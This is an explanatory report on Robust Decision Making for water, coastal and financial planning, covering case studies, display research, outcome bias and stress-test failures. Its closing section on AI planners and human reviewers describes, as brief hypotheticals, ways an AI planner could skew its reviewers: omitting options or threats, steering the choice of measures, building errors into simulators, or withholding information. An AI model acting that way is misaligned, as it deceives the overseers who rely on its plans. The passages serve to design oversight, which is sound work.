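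Robustness analysis can show the Colorado River states that they are heading for a legal dispute, but it can't settle that dispute. The 1922 compact forbids the Upper Basin to deplete the river's flow at Lee Ferry, the dividing point between the basins, below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years, though the states disagree about what that requires. In critically dry futures, the median ten-year flow there is 73.9 million acre-feet under the Preferred Alternative, and it is below 75 million under four of the six alternatives.

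### California, Louisiana and sub-Saharan Africa

RAND tested the long-range plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier east of Los Angeles. In *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change for water management agencies in the American West* (2010), Lempert and Groves found that the plan became very expensive in futures that combined much less rain, a larger climate effect on imported water than expected, and less rain soaking into the groundwater basin. Letting the agency add measures as conditions changed cut the number of high-cost futures by 72%. Starting the recycling and groundwater storage programmes sooner, then monitoring the balance of supply and demand before paying for more measures, cut it by more than 80%.

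The recommended plan consisted largely of projects the agency already intended to carry out. The analysis changed when those projects should start and added signposts for the rest of the plan. The paper is good evidence of what the analysis recommended but weaker evidence of what the agency would have done without it.

Louisiana used simulation results to choose the projects in its 2012 coastal master plan. The state's coastal authority had almost 400 candidates, including levees, marsh restoration and raised houses, and about $50 billion to spend over 50 years. Simulators estimated how much land each project would build and how much flood damage it would prevent under a few scenarios for sea-level rise, sinking ground and other conditions. A planning tool from RAND then assembled sets of projects that fitted the budget, and officials compared sets that favoured land with sets that favoured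 flood protection. The final plan, which the legislature approved unanimously, had 109 projects and divided the money roughly equally between the two goals.

The detailed simulators were slow, which is one reason the planners used only a few scenarios, while the Colorado analysts used hundreds. The master plan therefore drew more on RDM's comparison of plans across futures than on its search for unexpected failures. Inclusion in the plan did not guarantee that a project would be built. In 2025, after work had begun, the state cancelled its largest restoration project, a channel to carry river sediment into the Barataria basin, because of rising costs and opposition from the fishing industry.

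The World Bank study *Enhancing the Climate Resilience of Africa's Infrastructure* (Cervigni, Liden and colleagues, 2015) tested existing plans for dams, irrigation and power lines in sub-Saharan Africa against a wide range of climate projections. It covered seven river basins and the region's four power pools. In the driest futures, hydropower revenue was 5% to 60% lower than expected under the historical climate, depending on the basin. In the wettest, the dams were too small to use the extra water, and the forgone revenue was 15% to 130% of the same baseline. To find a robust plan, the analysts worked out the best investments for each of several climates, then looked for the set with the smallest regrets across all of them.

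The wet futures matter because a planner who prepared only for drought would build less and lose money if the rain came. The study did not belong to any utility or ministry, so it had no plan of its own to change. Its main practical result was the Africa Climate Resilient Investment Facility, which the World Bank and African partners later set up to help governments account for climate risk when designing individual projects.

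### What it costs and how often it matters

The Colorado analysis illustrates the effort involved. The draft tested eight versions of the alternatives against 1,200 futures each, which required 9,600 runs of the river model. The output went into separate models of electricity, water temperature, fish and dust. The agency ran more than 100 robustness and vulnerability analyses for 17 kinds of resource, from hydropower to air quality. Agreeing on what counted as acceptable performance took three to six meetings with specialists for each resource. Consulting firms helped throughout, and the agency wrote its own version of PRIM.

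Small towns and many national water ministries could not do this kind of analysis themselves. A 2016 review by Bhave and colleagues, *Barriers and opportunities for robust decision making approaches to support climate change adaptation in the developing world*, found that case studies in developing countries were rare, although those countries often have the most infrastructure still to build. A poor country can bring in outside analysts, as in the World Bank's study, but after they leave it may have no one who can rerun the models when conditions change.

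Building a skilled staff also takes time. The Bureau of Reclamation first used these methods in 2012 and funded research on them through the following decade. It describes the 2026 draft as their first use in a river decision covering many resources at once.

It is hard to say how often an analysis changes a decision, because nobody can observe what people would have decided without it. These accounts also come largely from the organisations that did or commissioned the work, which have little reason to publish a study that officials ignored. The four cases suggest that analysis affects which options people consider more than which one they choose. RAND's tool selected projects for Louisiana because the state had already agreed on a budget and goals. On the Colorado River, where the states had not agreed on the cuts or who owed them, the same kind of evidence ruled out some proposals and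 widened the range of cuts under discussion, but the parties still went to court.

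## How decision makers read the results

The draft rules for the Colorado River were based on 9,600 model runs, far more than anyone could read, so negotiators and officials worked from tables and charts analysts made from them. A council approving a plan would do the same. How much the testing helps decision makers depends partly on how they interpret the charts.

Researchers have studied whether people understand such displays, whether the displays change which plan people choose, and whether people then make better choices. These questions are easy to confuse but distinct. For example, a council could misread a chart, change its mind because of it and still choose the better plan.

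The simplest display lists each plan's pass rate. *Data visualisation for decision making under deep uncertainty* (Hadjimichael, Schlumberger and Haasnoot, 2024) describes four common charts, including the metro-style map of pathways from the previous sections.

A *trade-off curve* is a scatter plot with one dot for each plan. The section on overfitting had three plans that no other plan dominated, P, Q and S. The curve through them flattens as cost rises. Moving from P to Q removes seven days of shortage per decade for $20 million, or about $2.9 million for each day removed. Moving from Q to S removes four days for $30 million, or $7.5 million for each. Analysts can use the colour and size of the dots to show more measures, but Hadjimichael and colleagues warn that such plots quickly become hard to read beyond three measures.

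A *failure map*, or contour plot, has an uncertain input on each axis, such as rainfall and the price of imported water, and colours the area where the plan fails. The town's simulator has 13 other inputs. If the analyst holds them at their averages, an area can look safe even though the plan fails there whenever a pump breaks down for a long time. If the analyst varies them, the colour has to show the share of runs in which the plan fails. The two kinds of map can look alike, so readers need to know which kind they are looking at.

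### Reading a parallel-axis plot

A *parallel-axis plot* can show more measures at once. Each measure has its own vertical axis, usually with the best value at the top, and each plan is a line that crosses each axis at the plan's value for that measure. In the table below, the last two measures are new and invented. The number in brackets is the plan's height on the axis, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

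| Plan | Cost | Shortage per decade | Summer flow left in the river | Electricity use per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $40 million (1) | 12 days (0) | 70% (0.67) | 2 GWh (1) |
| Q | $60 million (0.6) | 5 days (0.64) | 50% (0) | 4 GWh (0.75) |
| S | $90 million (0) | 1 day (1) | 80% (1) | 10 GWh (0) |

S's line is at the bottom for cost, at the top for shortage and river flow, and at the bottom again for electricity. All three lines cross between the cost and shortage axes, so the plans that do better on one measure do worse on the other. No line is above another on every axis. If one were, the lower plan would be dominated and the council could drop it.

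Crossing lines show conflicts only between neighbouring axes. Four axes make six pairs, and any one drawing puts only three of those pairs side by side. Shortage and electricity conflict as sharply as shortage and cost, because the order of the plans is exactly reversed from one to the other, but the reader can't see this here without rearranging the axes.

The scale can also mislead, because each axis here runs from the worst plan on the chart to the best. If the river flows had been 79%, 78% and 80%, that axis would look much the same, even though the differences would hardly matter.

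A hurried reader may just pick the plan whose line is highest on average, which is P at 0.67, against 0.5 for each of the other two. If someone adds a $290 million plan that nobody would choose, with its other values inside the existing ranges, the cost axis stretches. S's height on that axis then rises from 0 to 0.8, which lifts its average to 0.7, above P's. An expensive extra plan can change which line looks best, in the same way that it changed the regret scores.

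### What people understood

Schlumberger, Šakić Trogrlić and colleagues (2025), in *A pathways analysis dashboard prototype for multi-risk systems*, tested several of these displays on 54 people, 42 of whom worked in research. They used an interactive website to compare plans for floods and droughts on the River Waal in the Netherlands, and answered questions for which the researchers had defined the correct answers. Average scores were between 71% and 80%, depending on expertise.

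For one question, participants had to pick the plan that was most robust across all the objectives. Each saw the results in one of three forms, chosen at random. None of the 13 people with a parallel-axis plot answered correctly, compared with about 30% of those with a *heatmap*, a table that shows values as colours. With stacked bars, which join a plan's results on each objective end to end, 1 of 9 people answered correctly when a bug drew equal results at different lengths, and 8 of 10 did after the researchers fixed it.

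Participants still liked the parallel-axis plot and said they would use it again, though they were less confident in their answers. If the researchers had asked only for opinions, the plot would have seemed successful.

The score of 0 out of 13 is not entirely the readers' fault, because the website explained that robustness counted across objectives but not how to combine them. The stacked bars combined the objectives for readers, and the shortest bar was the right answer. But adding up objectives requires deciding how much each one counts, and a farmer who cared mostly about crops might reasonably have chosen another plan. A parallel-axis plot leaves that decision to the reader, which is a good reason to use one, except for questions whose right answer depends on weights already chosen.

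Some participants didn't understand what "robustness" meant, and one called its calculation a black box. The researchers had designed the website for workshops in which someone would explain the case, but they tested it without that help. Most participants were also researchers rather than the officials who would use the website. Officials might do worse if the charts are unfamiliar, or better if they know the river.

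Describing failures in words or simple limits raises similar problems. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, ran two experiments on the results of scenario discovery. Rotating the space of inputs, which combines several inputs into one, gives simpler and more accurate descriptions, but users preferred these mainly when the combined inputs were similar in concept. For instance, household demand and farm demand add up to an obvious total, while a mixture of rainfall and interest rates has no clear meaning.

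Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about traditional qualitative scenarios and computer-generated ones. The experts found the qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what an analysis should cover. They thought the computer-generated scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options. This suggests using both, at different stages. However, these are experts' opinions about what would be useful, and the Dutch test shows that people can like a display that they misread.

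Hadjimichael and colleagues see an opportunity in software that generates text. A language model might generate a sentence such as "the plan fails mainly in long droughts", which is easy to follow. But a council would also need the coverage and density of each such claim, which ordinary software can recalculate from the stored runs. Researchers could test these texts by asking readers questions with known answers, as Schlumberger and colleagues did with charts.

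### Pass rates and probabilities

A pass rate is the share of tested futures in which a plan succeeds, and the most tempting mistake is to read it as a probability. Suppose the town's plan passes in 320 of 400 futures, and a councillor concludes that it has an 80% chance of working. The plan passes in 96% of the 200 futures that resemble the past climate and 64% of the 200 that are drier, so the overall rate depends on how many of each were tested.

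| Councillor's chance of a drier climate | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% |

The councillor's 80% is right, at best, for someone who weights the two climates equally, as the analysts' sample did.

According to *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, modellers may combine scenarios into a probability forecast only if the set represents the full uncertainty about the influential inputs and each scenario has a likelihood. They can then weight the results, as in the table, and update the weights when new evidence arrives. Without agreed likelihoods, a table with several rows is less misleading than one figure.

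Even if analysts call 400 futures "plausible", a council may still think of them as likely. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, ran a controlled experiment in which people assigned values to extreme outcomes in a simulated planning exercise. The values did not differ significantly between the group given the word "probable" and the group given "plausible", but a third group, given "surprising", chose more extreme values. When analysts ask experts for the limits of an input's range, they may therefore get wider ranges by asking what would surprise them.

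Two plans that each pass in 80% of futures may both fail in the same 20%, or each in a different 20%. If the failures differ, decision makers can ask which set worries them more, or look for a plan that combines the strengths of both.

A clearer report would say: "The plan met the town's target in 320 of the 400 futures we tested, including 192 of the 200 futures like the past and 128 of the 200 drier ones. These counts do not give the chance that the plan will work." Readers need to know what the town's target is as much as they need that warning. Users of the Colorado River website set their own requirements, so they at least knew what "pass" meant.

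### What changed people's choices

Someone can read a chart correctly and still ignore it when making a decision. Hadjimichael and colleagues give the example of a person who knows what error bars are but doesn't take them into account. They knew of no systematic tests of how different charts influence decisions in complex settings where people hold conflicting views. Researchers have tested more basic choices about presentation, such as whether to show scenarios or forecasts.

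Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. All participants used software that encouraged them to explore a large and varied set of strategies. Some saw the uncertainty presented as forecasts based on best-estimate probabilities, and others saw it presented as scenarios. Both groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but the scenario group chose strategies that did well over the full range of uncertainty significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

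This is the most direct evidence that the RDM way of presenting results affects decisions. The effect probably comes from attention to worst cases, which also favours the overly cautious plans that Wald's rule selects.

Decision makers may need little encouragement to choose cautiously. In *Aided and unaided decisions with imprecise probabilities in the domain of losses* (Budescu, Broomell and colleagues, 2014), people chose between actions whose losses depended on drawing balls from an urn with only partly known contents. They preferred safe actions even when these were expensive, and the preference grew stronger as the range of possible probabilities widened.

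Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which between 20 and 60 are red. Drawing a red ball costs $100, and a player can pay $50 to avoid the draw. A player who assumes 40 red balls, the middle of the range, expects to lose $40 by drawing and will not pay, while a player who assumes the worst case of 60 expects to lose $60 and will pay.

The researchers tested two decision aids. One asked people for their own probabilities and calculated the expected value of each action. The other graphed the expected values over the whole range of plausible probabilities. For the urn above, the graph would show that the draw costs less than $50 on average whenever there are fewer than 50 red balls, which is three quarters of the range. Both aids made people less inclined to avoid vague risks, and the type of aid affected how they approached the problem. Wald's rule predicted people's choices fairly well. So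 did expected value based on guessed probabilities, especially when the range was narrow or people had an aid.

The urn and the fishery are very different tasks, so the two studies don't show how a council would respond to both kinds of display. But a reviewer who sees only a plan's failures may well become more cautious, and also seeing the point where the plan stops being the better choice may reduce that caution. An analyst should show both, along with the results of doing nothing.

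Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied experts at workshops where three US transport agencies considered real decisions about freight investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports, for the next 30 years. The scenarios were stories about the future, presented with videos and brochures, rather than simulation results. Each expert worked in a group on one scenario, then heard how all the groups had judged the investments. The experts answered the same questionnaire before the workshop, after working on their scenario and at the end.

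After working with several scenarios, experts at an ocean port changed 198 of 285 judgements, about 70%, but their average confidence stayed at 81%. In earlier experiments with students, confidence had fallen in one and risen in another.

Considering a single scenario tended to move the port experts' judgements towards what their group had found in it. When the group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, about half the general rate. A vivid account of one failure could therefore turn a council against a plan even if that failure is rare in the ensemble, which gives whoever chooses the account some power over the decision.

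In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency each chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, giving 351 answers. The share of answers choosing the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. The share choosing one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%, and the share choosing the most flexible option, only setting money aside, rose from 7% to 11%.

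This is encouraging for adaptive plans, but the workshops had no control group. The experts spent the day discussing the investments with colleagues, which alone could have changed their answers. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible options. And the statistical test treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Whether they chose better

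These changes were not necessarily improvements. Phadnis and colleagues point out that nobody can judge scenario planning by how a decision turns out, because too many other things affect the outcome. An experiment with an invented fishery avoids this problem because the researchers can run each chosen strategy and see what happens to the fish. According to Columbia Climate School's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the project behind the fishery study planned to measure how often people found the successful adaptive strategy, or made the "right" decision.

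It is hard to say which choice is right. Someone who trusts the forecast and picks the strategy with the best average result is reasoning correctly if the forecast's probabilities are sound. Counting robust choices as better assumes that the probabilities are unsound, or that avoiding bad outcomes matters more than the average result.

Better forecasts don't guarantee better decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses classic examples from fisheries management to show that choosing the model with the most accurate forecasts can sometimes lead to worse results for the fishery. Similarly, a reservoir model might predict ordinary years very closely but miss the droughts that the town built the reservoir for. An experiment that tests a display therefore needs to check people's decisions as well as the accuracy of their beliefs about the future.

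Researchers could test each participant's chosen plan in futures that no display had shown, and score it on several measures chosen in advance. These measures might still conflict. If people who saw scenarios chose the town's cautious plan and people who saw forecasts chose the ambitious one, the first group would have done better in the worst future and the second on average. The town would then have to decide whether it cares more about the worst case or the average.

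## Judging afterwards whether the method worked

The town will carry out its plan only once. The best plan anyone could have chosen at the time may fail, and a careless one may succeed because it happens to rain. People still judge the decision by its result, even though the result is a poor guide to the decision's quality.

### Outcome bias

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information both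 times. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but those seven also gave higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

People also judge a cautious decision more harshly when it turns out to have missed a gain. In a later experiment, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. People may similarly blame a council that rejects the ambitious plan if the region then booms.

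Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome can be fair evidence about a decision if the person who made it knew things that the judge doesn't, especially if that person had a motive to mislead. A reviewer may be in the judge's position with a plan from an AI system, so a failure is a good reason to look for information the system had but left out.

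### How much one result can tell

Suppose the planner gives a plan a 90% chance of working and a sceptic gives it 60%. The sceptic then puts the chance of failure at 40% and the planner puts it at 10%, so a failure favours the sceptic by 4 to 1. A success favours the planner by only 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1.

Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the planner's claim by 1.5, so someone who starts at even odds needs eight successes in a row to reach 20 to 1 (1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26). Even if the planner is right, eight plans will all succeed only 43% of the time, and each failure cancels more than three successes, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about 13 plans on average.

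The results also have to be independent. If ten neighbouring towns adopt similar plans and all the plans fail in the same drought, that is closer to one failure than to ten. An AI system that schedules a town's pumps every week could build up a long record within a year, but that record would be weak evidence about the quality of its plan for a dam.

This calculation assumes that somebody has claimed a 90% chance. RDM analysts claim something different, for instance that the plan met its target in 360 of the 400 futures they chose. If the plan then fails, they can reply that the real future resembled one of the other 40. A reviewer also cannot collect many plans with a 90% pass rate and check whether nine in ten succeeded, as people do with weather forecasts, because the pass rate depends on which futures the analysts chose.

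### Checks that work with a single future

Other claims in an RDM analysis are easier to test against events. After the plan has run for some years, analysts can put the actual rainfall, prices and population into the original simulator. If the simulator shows full wells when the real ones are dry, its equations are wrong, or the town didn't follow the plan. If it reproduces the shortage, it has passed a test, and analysts can then check whether the ensemble contained any future like the real one.

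The same rerun can show how the rejected plans would have fared. *Retrospective policy evaluation*, a definition from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, includes comparing a policy with a modelled alternative like this, as well as the simpler comparison with its original targets. Comparing the chosen plan with the rejected ones measures how much worse it did, but a large gap can still be due to bad luck.

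An ensemble can still be good if it doesn't contain the real future. Elder and colleagues calculated that with 15 independent inputs, the odds are about even that at least one will take an extreme value. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the input that went outside its range affected the result. Containing the real future is only a weak test of an ensemble, because analysts can always widen the ranges.

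Scenario discovery identifies conditions in advance, which allows a sharper test. In the earlier example, the town's plan failed in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a box of 160 futures contained 120 of the failures. The rival claim is that the identified conditions make no difference, so the plan fails 20% of the time whether or not they hold.

| What happens | Chance if the box is right | Chance if the conditions make no difference | What the result favours |
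|---|---|---|---|
| The conditions occur and the plan fails | 75% | 20% | The box, by 3.8 to 1 |
| The conditions occur and the plan works | 25% | 80% | The rival, by 3.2 to 1 |
| They don't occur and the plan fails | 9.5% | 20% | The rival, by 2.1 to 1 |
| They don't occur and the plan works | 90.5% | 80% | The box, by 1.1 to 1 |

These percentages are shares of the futures the analysts simulated, so the ratios are rough. The most likely result is that the plan works and the conditions never occur, which would be almost no evidence about whether the method worked.

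RAND's 2013 report on the Colorado River identified conditions under which the rules it tested would fail to keep Lake Mead high enough. It is hard to check whether the report was right, because in 2019 the states agreed to extra cuts that were not part of those rules. When people change a plan in response to a warning, nobody can observe whether the original plan would have failed.

### Bank stress tests before 2008

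The financial crisis of 2007–08 was an unusually large test of a related method, the *macro stress test*, in which a central bank or regulator calculates whether a country's banks would survive a shock such as a deep recession. Many countries had run these tests shortly before the crisis, and the results are on record.

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) write in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* that they knew of no macro stress test that had identified the growing weakness before the crisis. On 19 August 2008, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient, but the system collapsed within weeks. Borio and colleagues conclude that the tests gave policymakers a false sense of security and so were part of the problem.

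That verdict benefits from hindsight. A fairer test uses only what people could have known when they made the decision. Alfaro and Drehmann did this in *Macro stress tests and crises* (2009) for 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974. For each crisis they fitted a simple model of economic growth to the data available beforehand. They took the model's worst past forecasting error as the shock, applied it a year before the crisis, and compared the simulated fall in growth with the real one.

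| Crises | Number | Simulated shock milder than what followed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Growth averaged over 2% in the three years before | 29 | 83% |
| Growth averaged under 2% | 14 | 36% |
| Crises that began in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 100% |

A shock taken from history was therefore least adequate where the economy had been doing well, which is also when people tend to worry least. In 28 of the 43 cases, the model's statistical relationships broke down around the time of the crisis, so a harsher shock alone would not have made the model reliable.

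Alfaro and Drehmann tested their own simple model, not the ones regulators had used, and they looked only at crises. Their figures show how often such a test would have been too mild, but not how often a harsher one would have wrongly flagged sound banks.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines a test that a US regulator used from 2002 to set how much capital Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of American mortgage finance, had to hold against losses. Both held more than the test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

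The regulator had estimated its model from mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending standards had changed. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter on recent loans, its predicted defaults rose sharply from 2005. When they also added variables such as borrowers' credit scores, the test showed a shortage of capital a year before the companies failed.

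The stress scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices rose for the first two and a half years and then fell by 11%, but they actually fell by 18%. With the real price path, the improved model would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006. Nobody knew that path in 2006, but the regulator could have updated its model at any time, so Frame and colleagues treat the stale model as a fault in the test. They say the mild scenario helps to explain why the companies failed despite the test, but they don't count it as a fault, since guarding against every possible fall in prices might cost more than it is worth.

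Bank stress tests usually covered only a few scenarios. An ensemble that varied house prices and default rates widely might have revealed Fannie Mae's weakness, if somebody had accepted the ranges. Borio and colleagues give the example of the gap between two short-term interest rates, which had stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points and then rose above 3 points. They think nobody would have taken seriously a test that assumed such a rise.

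Testing more futures would not have corrected a wrong model either. Borio and colleagues imitated a common test of securities backed by loans, which treated them as company bonds with the same credit rating. They assumed the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and a price fall three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. The securities did worse in reality than in the test for every rating except the highest.

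Borio and colleagues think stress tests work better after a crisis has begun, when people know the weak points and will accept harsh assumptions. Regulators have kept using them in calm times too. CEPR's *Stress Testing and Macroprudential Regulation* reports that passing the annual test became the binding regulatory constraint for most large global banks in the United States and Europe.

### Evaluations of scenario methods

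Evidence on whether planning with scenarios helps organisations is thin. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND Europe researched, reviewed 52 studies and found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits people often claim for it. RAND had developed one of these methods, so its researchers had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

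Only one of the studies measured the performance of organisations. In two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, firms that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. That is a correlation, and profitable firms may have more money for planning. The review found no study that thoroughly checked how organisations had done after looking for robust strategies.

The record on surprises was also poor. A US commission had examined 20 sets of national security scenarios and found that they mostly extended current worries. Another comparison covered 22 scenario studies, and none of the studies that used models included a surprise. That is a warning for RDM, which depends on models, although the review came out before most RDM applications.

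Laboratory studies of users, described in the previous section, have since filled part of the gap, but they test individual displays and choices. The official reviews of the Thames and Dutch plans check whether the plans still suit current conditions, so they cannot show whether another method would have produced better plans.

Researchers can also compare planning methods directly in a simulated world. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) compared RDM with the pathways method in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*. Bartholomew and Kwakkel made a similar comparison with their three searches for lake policies.

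A harder contest would keep the true simulator secret. The organisers would build it and give the competing teams an imperfect copy and some years of data. One team would plan with RDM, another would optimise for its best forecast, and the organisers would run every plan through the secret simulator thousands of times. This would test how well each method works when its model is wrong, which a contest inside a shared simulator can't do. The result would still depend on the secret simulator, and if the organisers made it steady and predictable, the forecasters would probably win.

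Without waiting for the result, reviewers can also judge how people made a decision. Decision analysts look for explicit goals, the best available evidence, careful attention to trade-offs, a range of viewpoints, and rules that the parties accept. These criteria avoid outcome bias, but they can miss a mistaken model. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent almost a decade developing its test and published it in full. Prominent economists concluded that a company that met the standard had "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

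### Claims and the records they need

| Claim | How to check it | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The plan passed in 360 of 400 futures | Repeat the runs | Code, futures, random seeds, pass mark |
| The simulator represents the system | Rerun it with what actually happened | The version used, the plan as carried out, measurements |
| The plan fails mainly under certain conditions | Compare failures with the conditions, over many plans | The box with its coverage and density, dated before the events |
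| The ensemble was wide enough | See whether the real values stayed inside, and whether any that didn't mattered | Ranges, and the reasons for them |
| The council chose reasonably | Judge it on what it knew | Rejected plans, their results, stated likelihoods |
| RDM produces better plans than another method | Contests in simulated worlds, or comparisons across many organisations | Plans from both methods, and measures chosen beforehand |

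Nobody can check the first five claims without the records. Frame and colleagues could rerun the mortgage test because the law required the regulator to publish its scenarios, equations and parameters. The two companies had not released data on individual loans, so the researchers used a large commercial dataset instead.

Frame and colleagues suggest that the same publication rule may have discouraged the regulator from updating the model, because every material change would have been cumbersome. The town could instead let its analysts change the simulator freely and store a dated copy each time they do. Someone other than the planner should hold the copies. Otherwise a planner whose plan has failed could add the conditions that made it fail to the list of warnings. A sealed ensemble can go into the same archive and stay secret until the town no longer needs it for testing.

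## Dividing the work between AI planners and human reviewers

Before a council approves a plan from an AI system, it has to decide who writes the plans, who looks for their weaknesses and who chooses between them. Good records let people judge a plan years after they approve it.

### The open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes a division of labour based on how organisations run large projects. In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt and several generative models produce many different plans. Other systems criticise and compare the plans, most of which are discarded, as is normal with generative models. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while others monitor the results. Drexler contrasts this with the usual picture of powerful AI, in which a single agent has its own goals, makes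 plans that nobody else may be able to read, and carries them out.

The work is divided by role, so the same powerful model could fill several roles. Drexler objects to merging planning, deciding, acting and auditing into one opaque process. In *Role Architectures* he leaves the choice to people, while AI systems help evaluate and explain the options. He also wants people to be able to review and revise the plan between steps, so that any one mistaken proposal or evaluation does limited harm. In his later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he points out that institutions already work this way, keeping their staff on task through authority, delegation and review without controlling anyone's thoughts.

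In this scheme, the planner has to describe its plan in writing so that other systems can act on it, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, he argues that people need to be able to interpret proposals more than the processes that develop them.

The model includes little detail on how the critics should do their job. A critic that reads a plan and gives an opinion may be swayed by good writing. Critics could instead use RDM to run the finished plan and find the conditions in which it fails. A reviewer who sees that the wells run dry in a plausible nine-year drought has a reason to send the plan back, even without knowing why the planner wants the pumps to start when the reservoir is 43% full. Understanding why the plan is good might require retracing a search through thousands of alternatives.

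Analysts have used scenario discovery to test finished plans written by people. Lempert describes applying it to Sacramento's 2016 regional transport plan, which the area's council of governments had proposed. The plan aimed to improve mobility and fairness while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases.

A simulator can only run a plan made of quantities and rules. "Work with the upstream city to secure supplies" can't fail a test because it doesn't specify what anyone will do, and a reviewer should return it for that reason alone. The plan people test must also be the one the other systems carry out. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced programmers treated a coding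 agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

### Who fills in the XLRM table

The four parts of the XLRM table need different arrangements, because a bad entry does different damage in each.

| Part | Who proposes | Who decides | How a planner could bias it | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levers (L) | Several AI planners, and people | People, who also set what no plan may include | Leaving out options | Rival planners with different instructions |
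| Measures (M) | The people affected, with AI asking questions | The council, before it sees results | Suggesting measures on which its own plan does well | A search for plans that score well but that people would hate |
| Uncertainties (X) | Rival AI systems, experts, opponents of the plan | People, who judge which futures are plausible | Leaving out a threat or narrowing a range | Rewards for finding failures |
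| Relationships (R) | Institutions with a record, with AI as programmer | Technical staff who answer to the council | Building its own mistake into the simulator | Independent evidence and a second simulator |

AI is well suited to searching for levers because a bad proposal wastes only the computing time needed to reject it. In the lake exercise that Pei and colleagues gave ChatGPT, they named an "environmental regulator" and the model suggested that the regulator could cap emissions, remove pollution or tax it.

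The danger is that a good plan may never be proposed, and so never tested. Suppose an AI planner offers the town 200 plans that all involve building something, and none raises the price of water in summer. This could happen because the planner's supplier sells desalination equipment, or because the planner learned mostly from engineering documents. The best of the 200 could then be worse than a plan that isn't on the list. The council can ask a second planner to meet the target without construction, and compare every plan with doing nothing. It also has to state what it will not accept, such as a plan that gives the planning system authority to sign contracts.

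People should choose the measures because the tests can't reveal a mistake in them. Every test uses the measures to score plans, so a plan that does badly on something nobody listed can still pass. But people often don't know what they want until someone asks. Participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand long tasks to other people and to AI systems, said that they often lacked a clear idea of what they wanted and would like the AI to guide them through writing a specification. In *The Platform*, Drexler describes designers turning informal wishes into performance criteria, and expects AI systems to help by talking the wishes through.

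That help could also decide which plan wins. Suppose plan A leaves the town short of water for 60 days in one year out of 30, and plan B leaves it short for 3 days every year. The average shortage is 2 days a year under A and 3 under B, so A wins. In the worst year the shortage is 60 days under A and 3 under B, so B wins. A planner that favoured A could get it chosen just by suggesting the average as the measure, so a separate system should ask the questions.

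Pei and colleagues prompted the language model to list separate objectives instead of adding them into one weighted score, a useful practice because it leaves the weights to people. The council could also ask a rival system for a plan that scores well on every listed measure but that residents would hate. It might return a plan that ends shortages by making water so expensive that poor households stop washing clothes. Residents who read it would realise that they had forgotten to list the size of water bills as a measure.

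Competing proposals help most when listing the uncertainties to test. A planner that benefits from having its plan approved has a reason to leave threats out, while a system rewarded for finding failures has a reason to include them. Reviewers should start with every uncertainty that anyone suggests, because including an irrelevant one uses some extra computing time, but omitting an important one can hide a disaster.

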